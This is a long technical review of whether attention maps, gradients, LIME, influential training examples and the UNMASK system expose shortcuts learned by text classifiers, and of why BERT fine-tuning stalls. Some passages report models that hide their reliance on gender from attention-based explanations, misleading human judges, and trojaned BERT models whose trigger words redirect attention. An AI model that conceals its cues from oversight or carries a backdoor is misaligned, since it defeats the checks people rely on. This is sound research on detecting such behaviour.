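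Averaging attention over heads can hide a cue even without a penalty. On the occupation task, after ordinary training, gendered words received 13.9% of the attention on average across heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most.

Pruthi and colleagues identified the workaround in simpler models. A model with attention directly on word vectors made the vectors of the forbidden words longer, which offset their small attention weights. A recurrent model passed information from the forbidden words to neighbouring words before attention was applied. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to pronouns to zero after training, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies. They had blocked such exchanges between words in BERT, but did not establish how BERT kept its accuracy.

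Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced the recurrent model's predictions. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender.

Low attention to a word therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores it, which matters most when the developer has a reason to hide something. These results don't show how often models use low-attention words after ordinary fine-tuning, which contains no such penalty.

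Attention can also be similar when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies cases where a language model is told not to use a certain word. When the model would very probably have used the word without that instruction, the word received 0.011 of the attention if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if it did not. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so a difference in a single head could have gone unnoticed.

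### Following words through the layers

In a transformer, a word can also affect the prediction indirectly, through other words. Suppose "slept" attends to "never" in the first layer and [CLS] attends only to "slept" in the second. The second layer's map shows no attention from [CLS] to "never", although information from "never" may have reached the classifier. DeRose and colleagues traced such links on screen, while Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, calculated their combined strength.

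Their method, attention rollout, first averages each layer's maps over the heads. It then mixes in the identity matrix I, because each layer adds a token's old vector back to the new one, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$\hat A^l=0.5A^l+0.5I,\qquad R=\hat A^L\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^1$$

With the tokens in the order [CLS], "never", "slept", suppose that the second-layer row of [CLS] is (0, 0, 1) and the first-layer row of "slept" is (0, 0.8, 0.2). Mixing in the identity gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). If [CLS] attended only to itself in the first layer, its rollout row is

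$$0.5\times(1,0,0)+0.5\times(0,0.4,0.6)=(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.3)$$

"Never" now has a share of 0.2. This share is an estimate of how the words mix, and it still omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. It also has no sign, so a word that supports the label looks the same as one that opposes it.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the scores in the final [CLS] row was 0.29 for ordinary attention and 0.71 for rollout. In one sentence that the model got wrong, rollout gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Changing that noun to singular flipped the model's decision, so the noun was responsible for this error.

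Rollout helped much less with a fine-tuned model. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the SST-2 film reviews, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Gradients are also an imperfect measure, but trusting rollout on a new classifier without further checks would be hard to justify. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the lack of benchmarks that define relevance independently of the network under study. In generative models, rollout also favours early tokens, because every later token can attend to them.

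### How attention sinks produce false alarms

Early tokens in generative models also attract attention because the first token is usually an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) explain why this happens in the smallest GPT-2. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, maths problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, an average of 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of each input went to the first token.

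The explanation starts with the score that token i gives to token j. GPT-2 adds a constant vector $b_Q$ to every query, and one part of the score comes from this constant alone:

$$\Delta_j=b_Q\,(x_jW_K)^T$$

Here $x_j$ is token j's vector and $W_K$ turns it into a key. The term does not contain $x_i$, so it raises or lowers token j's score equally for every token that attends to it. Suppose it adds 3 to the first of 20 tokens whose scores are otherwise equal. The first token's weight rises from 0.05 to

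$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+19}\approx 0.51$$

The term is large for the first token because of its position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word's vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large components. In most later layers, the key matrices and the query constant are also strongest in those components, which makes $\Delta_1$ large.

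Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the model. Removing the query constant left 45% of the sink. Giving the first token the second token's position vector left only 3%. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrices that correspond to the large components left 65%, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. Erasing the first word's own vector left 99.7%, so the sink hardly depends on the word itself.

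Not all models have this circuit. Many architectures develop sinks without a query constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks can arise in different ways. A correction that works for GPT-2 may therefore not work for other models.

A word can look like a shortcut just because it often comes first. Suppose a GPT-2 classifier receives reviews without a prompt, and "My" opens more unfavourable reviews than favourable ones. A word ranking that combines attention with labels, like Ren and Xiong's, would put "My" near the top. The correlation is real, but the model attends to "My" because of its position, and its predictions may not depend on the word at all. One can check this by putting a neutral word first and moving "My" further back. If the high weight stays with the first position, the weight is not evidence that the model relies on "My". A fixed prompt before every review prevents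 this false alarm, since the prompt's first token then becomes the attention sink.

### Actor names planted in film reviews

In the most complete test of a shortcut in attention, Eshuijs and colleagues planted the artefact themselves. They shortened IMDb reviews to two sentences and replaced actors' names in a few of the 24,862 training reviews, so that one arbitrarily chosen actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared in favourable reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, in unfavourable ones. They gave GPT-2 each review in a prompt that offered "A" for negative and "B" for positive, then compared the model's scores for the two letters.

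They then tested about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original name, the "good" actor and the "bad" one. The table gives accuracy when 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72, contained a planted name. (One passage in the paper gives 0.03%, but that would be only seven reviews.)

| Correct label | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
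| Unfavourable | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average. It fell by 72 points when 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name and by 11 points when 0.1% did. Only the name changes between versions of a review, so the drop in accuracy shows that the predictions depend on the names, without any need to look at attention.

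Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where in the model the name has its effect. They ran a favourable review with the "bad" actor's name, then ran it with a random name of the same length and gender and stored the model's internal values. They then reran the first version, replacing one component's output with the stored one. If this moved the scores back towards "positive", that component had helped the name affect the answer.

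In the model described in detail, head 2 in layer 11 had the largest direct effect, followed by two heads in layer 10. No feed-forward network had much direct effect, but the one in the first layer was the main source of these heads' input, with smaller contributions from later ones. The layer 11 head also attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards the associated label.

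Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the feed-forward networks retrieve information about the actor, and that the late heads carry it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They call this a premature decision. In GPT-2, a name's vector contains no information about the words after it, so what the heads copy from it cannot reflect the rest of the review.

They tested this account by patching only these components. In favourable reviews, replacing a random name with the "bad" actor lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. When they kept the random name in the text and patched in only these components' values from the "bad" actor's run, accuracy was 72.1%. The components reproduce a bit more than half the effect, and the rest comes through other paths in the model.

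These results led to a detection method that combines weight with contribution. It selects heads whose output strongly favours one label, then scores each input token:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in H}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

$A_{T,i}$ is the attention that the last token T gives to token i, and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. LD is the score the resulting vector would give "A" minus the score it would give "B". Suppose a name has an attention weight of 0.4 and an LD of 3, while a comma has a weight of 0.5 and an LD of 0.1. Multiplying weight by LD gives 1.2 for the name and 0.05 for the comma, although the comma has the higher weight. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, this one takes the vector's direction into account.

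The method separated planted names from random ones about as reliably as LIME, an attribution method that reruns the model on many altered texts. It left a wider gap between the two groups' scores and needs only one run of the model. But Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a token can score high because it has collected information from the words before it. In a review the model has processed correctly, that token might be the final full stop.

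Finally, they disabled the heads the method had selected. Accuracy rose from about 32% to 62% on unfavourable reviews with the "good" actor, and from about 63% to 81% on favourable reviews with the "bad" actor. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. Kovaleva and colleagues had also disabled heads in BERT, but they could not separate a shortcut from legitimate word matching. Here, accuracy changed mainly on reviews with planted names, so disabling the heads removed much of the shortcut and affected little else.

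This was still a favourable case for finding a shortcut, because the names were easy to locate and the only model tested was GPT-2, from 2019. When the planted names were rarer, their effect spread over more components. The most important head eventually treated planted and random names alike, so an attention map of that head would not have revealed the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues do not say exactly how rare the names had to be, and the effect on accuracy was also small at the lowest frequencies. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a current generative model.

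### When disabling a head changes nothing

A study of chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to interpret a negative result. It used image models, which divide a picture into patches and compute attention between them. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that attended more to the top left corner than to the lungs in 62% of 200 images. Hospitals often print text in that corner. When the researchers painted over it with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half on average in these images and stayed the same in the others.

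Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a classifier fine-tuned on X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head favoured the corner and 5.2% of the rest. When they disabled three such heads, predictions changed for 9.8% and 11.7% respectively. They conclude that the model stores the printed text redundantly, so other heads make up for the missing ones.

The numbers would be the same if the classifier ignored the text. Painting over the corner showed that the text affects attention, but the researchers don't report whether it also changed the diagnosis, as it would if the text were a shortcut. They also found the head in a model pre-trained on ordinary images, so its preference for the corner existed before any training on X-rays. Redundancy is possible, but establishing it requires first showing that the text changes the prediction, as Eshuijs and colleagues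 did with names.

### What a map can support alone

An attention map measures attention directly, so with suitable controls it can show that a head attends more to "never" after training on MNLI than after training on a balanced version of the data. It can rarely rule out that a word influenced the prediction, because softmax gives every token some weight unless it is masked, and a small weight on a vector with a large norm may be enough.

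Editing "never" out of the input without changing the correct label tests whether the prediction depends on the word. Removing whole passages is a rougher version of this test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which defends attention as a partial explanation of which laws apply to a case, checks how predictions change when the most-attended sentences are removed. This check needs a comparison with removing random sentences, since removing any part of a text can change a prediction.

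Testing whether a particular head carries the word's effect is a separate step that requires disabling or patching that head. If the head does carry the effect, this should change predictions more on inputs that contain the cue than on inputs that don't, and more than disabling other heads does. If editing the word changes the prediction but disabling the head does not, the word can probably influence the prediction through another part of the model. If neither changes the prediction, the high attention weight most likely did not reflect reliance on the word.

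## How well does attention find artefacts compared with other methods?

Without a complete list of a dataset's artefacts, we can't tell how many a method misses. Researchers therefore plant an artefact, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the method ranks it first. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, planted actor names in film reviews. Most such tests have evaluated other methods, not attention.

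### How to build a test with a known answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1" into copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to its token, regardless of the text. They add these copies to the original data, making the dataset 20% larger, and fine-tune a model on the mixture. To confirm that the model uses the tokens, they test it on texts that all contain them. It must label nearly all of these texts correctly, and a model trained only on the original data must do no better than chance. BERT models trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7%. Those trained without them scored 50%, so the other words in those texts did not reveal the label.

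In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In a harder version, "#0" or "#1" counts only if a third special token is also present. In another, the label depends on whether "#0" or "#1" comes first. These two-token rules resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the other words. Each method is scored by precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. If the rule has two tokens and a method ranks one of them first and a film title second, its precision for that text is 0.5.

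Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, go further and remove the competing evidence. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

When r is 0.5, this limit is 50%. A model that gets 97% of 1,000 test texts right must therefore be using the cue, because it would have practically no chance of scoring that high by luck.

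### Attention misses the planted articles

Zhou and colleagues applied their test to attention. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their model was a recurrent network with a single attention layer, like those in the dispute between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter. It reached over 97% accuracy, yet articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The measure adds up the weights on all articles, so a model that put all its attention on one article in each review would have scored 100%.

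In a variation, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each version 11 times, always with over 97% accuracy:

| Which articles indicate the label | Articles measured | Share of words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Informative | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 points |
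| First half only | Informative | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 points |
| First half only | Uninformative | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 points |
| Second half only | Informative | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 points |

In the last version, the uninformative articles received the remaining 12.6%, about as much as the informative ones. One of the models trained on the first-half version attended almost exclusively to the right articles. Someone who inspected only that model would have concluded that attention works, but the pattern did not appear in the other runs.

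Information about "the" may have moved to neighbouring words before the attention layer, as in Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent model. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, but they found that articles stood out, if at all, only from their immediate neighbours. BERT mixes information across words differently, so the exact percentages may not carry over to it.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Almost all of these models selected articles nearly perfectly, since the prediction cannot depend on words outside the selection. But when only half the articles were informative, the models sometimes selected the uninformative ones too.

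### A trigger that does attract attention in BERT

A strong enough cue can dominate BERT's attention. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) examines models with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding training examples that pair a trigger word with a chosen label. In one example, some heads attend to "brilliant" in the clean review but switch to the trigger word, "entirely", when it is added. Heads that otherwise attend to [SEP] or to a neutral word like "acting" also switch.

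The study found that this switch was very common in poisoned models. It also used pruning, which removes parts of a network, to argue that the switch is the main cause of the abnormal predictions. This goes beyond looking at attention maps. However, removing a head also removes the values it carries, so pruning cannot isolate the effect of the attention weights. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the analysis with the same example, so it is not independent confirmation.

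We can learn little about ordinary artefacts from these results. An attacker designs the trigger to override the rest of the text, whereas "never" in MNLI only makes contradiction more likely. People also see the switch by comparing the same review with and without the trigger, which they can do only if they already know which word to suspect.

An unreviewed notebook from 2025 relates a ratio of attention weights to robustness in only three models. The model with the lowest ratio had the smallest drop in accuracy, but its standard accuracy was only 43%, so its accuracy had less room to fall. We can't conclude from this that a low ratio makes a model robust.

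### Gradients do better with the right settings

Bastings and colleagues did not include attention in their own comparison, because they considered earlier evidence against it sufficient. They tested attribution methods based on gradients and on altered texts. A gradient measures how much the model's output for a label would change with each component of a token's vector. To rank tokens, one has to turn these hundreds of numbers into a single score, and the choice matters a lot. If the components are 3, −4 and 1, their mean is 0, but the length of the vector is

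$$\sqrt{3^2+(-4)^2+1^2}\approx 5.1$$

The table gives the range of precision over three datasets (two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments) and the three kinds of planted rule:

| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient multiplied by the token's vector | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
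| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. LIME hides random subsets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Both take more computation than a plain gradient and do worse on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds a token's old representation back to the new one.

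The recurrent network's results show that an easy test can be misleading. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector found the planted token every time when there was only one, but precision fell to 0.35 for one of the two-token rules in long reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues also attribute to the mean. All the precision figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

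In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) use the better gradient score to search a whole dataset. For each text, they record the scores of its five top-ranked tokens in a vector with one position per vocabulary item, then group texts with similar vectors. In a test with planted two-token rules, one group contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else.

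Ebert and colleagues also tried this on 2,500 IMDb reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a rating like "3 out of 10". One of the five groups had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. Ratings appeared in 98% of its reviews, and it held half of all the reviews with ratings. When they grouped the reviews by a word-count statistic instead, ratings appeared in only 12% of the best group, hardly more than their 10% share of the whole sample. A "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its count alone is a weak clue.

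This approach resembles the attention totals of Wang and colleagues, but it keeps track of which words are important together. Ebert and colleagues note that their method could use any word score, which would include attention weights, but they did not try these.

### Which training examples taught the shortcut?

Highlighting input words can't reveal much on HANS, because every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore look for the MNLI training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlight words in those. MNLI hypotheses contain some words that aren't in the premise, so it is informative if the highlights fall on the words shared with the premise.

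In one study, researchers fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined HANS pairs that it wrongly classified as entailment. They combined methods for choosing influential training examples with methods for highlighting words in them. With the best combination, the top highlighted word occurred in both sentences of the training example 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen word. Combinations that chose examples by a gradient-based estimate of influence reached 38% to 40%, while those that chose them by similarity did much better. The score measures how often the highlighted word is shared, not whether people would recognise the overlap rule from it.

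For a single-word artefact, they used the ratings in IMDb reviews. They first confirmed that BERT uses them: replacing each rating with 10 minus the rating changed 34% of the predictions, while deleting it changed only 9%. The next figures are the share of test reviews for which a number from 1 to 10 appeared among a method's top five words:

| Method | Rating found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% |
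| Integrated gradients on the review itself | 78% |
| Influential training examples without highlights | 0% |
| Best combination of both approaches | 99% |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose all 100 test reviews because they contained a rating. They acknowledge that finding suitable validation examples is the main difficulty. A developer who doesn't suspect that ratings are an artefact wouldn't know to collect such reviews, though they could start with examples the model gets wrong.

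The search for unknown artefacts began with such errors. In a hate-speech dataset, the method flagged tokens including "white", "you", "@" and "!". Masking "white" changed a third of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Punctuation has no obvious connection to hate speech, but "white" can be legitimate evidence when it is part of an insult. The masking test shows that the model relies on the word, but not whether it is using the word as legitimate evidence or as an artefact.

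They also found that sentence structure influenced predictions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, yet only 23% of the predictions changed. An attention map may highlight "same", but it would not show which training questions led the model to respond to this form.

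Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students to find planted words that the model associated with a label. Each student used three methods on different planted artefacts and could test new inputs on the model. They found 3.7% of the artefacts with influential training examples alone, 31.6% with highlights on the input and 47.0% with highlights on the training examples. Most gave up early when the training examples had no highlights. With only nine sessions per method, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could be due to chance. The study did not include attention maps.

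### Artefacts that the user does not suspect

The students at least knew they were looking for words. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a spurious correlation that users haven't been warned about. They used image classifiers and did not test attention. In X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, they marked one class with a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

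They confirmed which models used the artefact as a shortcut and which did not by adding it to images that each model had not assigned to the associated class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and class.

The methods highlighted the tag fairly well in spurious models, but they also highlighted it in normal models. For gradient maps on the dog photographs, similarity to a map highlighting only the tag was 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one, out of a maximum of 1. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't tell from this whether the model was spurious or normal. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

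On images without the tag, the two models' maps differed somewhat, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.75 across the datasets. But a developer would need a normal model to notice the difference, and a developer who had one would have little need for the maps.

To see what people make of such explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median answers:

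| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient highlights | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Gradient highlights made people slightly more cautious about the spurious model, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Only participants who received both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. Concept scores measure how much the model's output depends on a concept that someone names in advance, such as a tag.

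*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown artefacts, and its assessment of some explanations is more favourable. No comparable study seems to have asked people to find an unknown artefact using attention maps.

### UNMASK proposes rules and edits them out

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) uses language models to suggest and test artefacts, rather than relying on a person to notice them. It needs no attention maps, and it distinguishes a regularity in the data from the model's use of that regularity.

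The first step is to show a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short rule in code that is true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise". For MNLI, it proposed 625 rules. Other steps corrected faulty code and merged rules that did nearly the same thing, leaving 172 rules.

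To test its rules, UNMASK splits 5,000 labelled examples into two parts and checks on the first part whether each rule is associated with a label. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 combinations, so about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. A correction for multiple tests limits these false discoveries, and the surviving rules must pass again on the second part. UNMASK then ranks the remaining rules by how strong, common and predictive they are and keeps the top ten.

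The first test, before any edits, uses examples where the rule applies but the label that usually goes with it is wrong. If the rule is "the hypothesis contains a negation word", these are pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis that are not contradictions. A model that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on non-contradictions without a negation word. A higher error rate is only indirect evidence, because pairs with negation may be harder for other reasons.

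The decisive step is the counterfactual edit. Suppose the premise is "The clerk left at noon" and the hypothesis is "The clerk did not stay until evening". UNMASK might change the hypothesis to "The clerk was gone by evening", which removes the negation without changing the correct label. It then computes the change in the probability of the suspected label y:

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid \text{edited pair})-p(y\mid \text{original pair})$$

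If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.50 to 0.35, Δp is −0.15. A rule counts as verified if the average fall is more than 0.03 and statistically significant.

GPT-4o writes the edits. The rule checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. In a direct audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label, so a few per cent of the measured effects come from faulty edits.

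The same nine MNLI rules were verified on BERT, and the same six on RoBERTa, for all three random seeds. The rule that failed on both models pairs "always" or "every" with "never" or "no". Its reported average Δp was −7.4 percentage points, larger in magnitude than for two rules that passed on BERT (−6.7 and −6.8). It applies to only 1% of contradiction pairs, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result, and the models could still be using the rule.

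Sentiment datasets offer a check on false alarms, because opinion words are legitimate evidence and should not be flagged as artefacts. UNMASK found ten opinion-word patterns in each review dataset. Five in SST-2 and eight in IMDb occurred often enough to test, and none passed the test on BERT, which is the right outcome. However, an edit that preserves the sentiment can replace one opinion word with another, and a model that relies entirely on opinion words would then give the same answer. The result therefore does not support Ravuru and Srivastava's suggestion that BERT ignores these words.

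On the dataset of online comments, all ten rules passed on BERT when the edits removed overlapping patterns together, but the interjection rule failed when the edits removed only the interjection pattern.

MNLI is a fairly easy test of discovery, because its artefacts have been well known since 2018 and a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which artefacts they use. A planted rule that has never been published would be a better test. UNMASK is also limited to what a short rule can express, so it cannot find something like a style of writing.

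They also tried the discovery steps on a newer dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, which is used to evaluate reward models (models that score a chatbot's answers during training). In the safety section of the dataset, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161. They didn't test a reward model, so the experiment showed a regularity in the data but not that a model uses it as a shortcut.

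### Cost, access and false alarms

Dataset statistics are the easiest place to start because they need no model. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lets dataset builders browse patterns of one or two words and their grammatical roles, see how many examples each pattern covers and check how strongly it favours one label. Jin and colleagues worked with a team that became suspicious when simple models matched human performance on its spatial-reasoning test. Such a tool can find an artefact before anyone trains a model on the data, but it cannot show whether a model will use that artefact.

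| Method | What it needs | Cost | Artefacts it can reveal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Model internals | One run per text, plus memory for the maps | Mostly single words | Attention sinks, position, words that matter legitimately |
| Gradients | Model internals | One run forward and one backward per text | Words and short combinations | Can highlight a cue that the model ignores, as in the image tests |
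| LIME | Predictions only | Hundreds or thousands of runs per text | Words and short combinations | More common with two-word rules |
| Highlights on training examples | Model internals and training data | A comparison with the training examples for each prediction | Also word overlap and sentence structure | A person has to interpret the highlights |
| Dataset statistics | Labelled data | No model runs | Any pattern that someone defines in advance | Regularities that the model does not use |
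| UNMASK | Labelled data and predicted probabilities | Repeated calls to two language models, plus runs on the edited texts | Anything that fits a short rule | Edits that change more than the cue |

For many current models, the choice of method depends on access. Developers who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't see its attention weights or gradients, but they can still edit inputs and compare the answers. Open-weight models allow all the methods in principle, although most of the evidence for these methods comes from BERT-size classifiers.

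Gradients found the planted tokens in BERT far more reliably than attention found the planted articles in a recurrent network. They also need only one additional backward pass, which weakens the usual argument for attention, that it takes almost no extra computation. Because the two results come from different models and different artefacts, they don't show which method is better on a fine-tuned transformer. Bastings and colleagues have published their altered datasets and trained models, so anyone could score BERT's attention weights on the same test.

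## Can attention show that a model has not learned its task?

A model that has learned a shortcut scores well on held-out data, so finding the shortcut requires another method. A stalled training run is usually easier to spot because the loss hardly falls. Attention maps are therefore useful for stalled runs only if they reveal the stall sooner than the loss does or help explain it.

### Stalled runs in BERT

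In 2020, two groups studied why the larger BERT often fails on small datasets. Both repeated fine-tuning and changed only the random seed, which determines the new classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 50 models on RTE with the optimiser most people then used for BERT. In 48% of the runs, accuracy ended below 55%, close to guessing.

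Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final accuracy is no higher than the accuracy of always predicting the most common label (53% for RTE). In ten failed runs, the training loss stayed close to ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives each label a probability of one half.

The same comparison works for imbalanced data. A model that has learned only how common each label is has a loss equal to the entropy of the labels. If nine in ten examples share a label, this is

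$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

Such a model has an accuracy of 90%, but a loss that stays at 0.33 shows that it has learned nothing about individual examples.

Mosbach and colleagues then compared the gradients of a failed and a successful run. Both had small gradients in the lower layers at first. In the successful run, the gradients began to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. Zhang and colleagues based their diagnosis on training losses and an analysis of the optimiser, and neither group needed attention maps.

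A stall is also weak evidence of a fault in the data, since the same data worked with other seeds. Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause the problem by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuning 25 models on each one. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed across all three. The number of steps mattered more than the number of examples. It is worth trying a few more seeds before attributing a stalled run to the dataset.

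### Why the first steps were too large

Both groups traced much of the problem to the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. At every step it changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. With the usual settings, m is only 1 − 0.9ᵗ of its proper size after step t, and v is only 1 − 0.999ᵗ of its proper size.

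Standard Adam divides by these fractions to correct the averages, but BERT's original code left out the correction. This makes each update too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1-0.9^t}{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}$$

At step 10, the factor is 0.65/0.10, or about 6.5. Three epochs on RTE take about 230 steps in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, and the factor is still 2.2 after the last step. Three epochs on MNLI take about 37,000 steps, and the factor drops below 1.3 within the first 1,000. This fits the observation that fine-tuning on MNLI is relatively stable.

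Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table gives the mean score over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its score is a correlation coefficient, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

| Dataset | Original recipe | With correction and 20 epochs |
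|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, an average run with the new recipe did about as well as the best of the 25 original runs, which reached 67.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the top layers of pre-trained BERT are a poor starting point for fine-tuning. They re-initialised up to six of these layers with random weights before fine-tuning, which raised mean accuracy on 1,000 examples from MNLI from 52.2% to 66.4%. Training for longer from the original weights did about as well, at 67.5%. Re-initialising erases whatever attention patterns the top layers learned in pre-training, which the models evidently didn't need. It also makes comparing attention in those layers before and after fine-tuning less informative, because the starting point is random.

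### Attention during a plateau

Other research gives attention a larger role in explaining why a loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained very small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers and must repeat the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping around to zero at 17. For an input beginning 3, 5, 16, the correct output begins 3, 8, 4.

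The loss stays on a plateau for a while and then drops suddenly. Because the task is artificial, Gopalani and Hu know which inputs matter for each output, and can compute the share of attention that falls on them:

$$\text{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of correct pairs. The formula uses absolute values because the main model has no softmax, so its weights can be negative. The share of attention on correct pairs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training. Much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling.

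This is the clearest evidence that attention can improve before the loss does, but the measure works only if someone already knows the correct pattern. One can also see the progress by counting repeated outputs, which doesn't require inspecting the model's internals. After 50 steps, about 80% of the output numbers were the same as the next one, and that share fell while attention improved.

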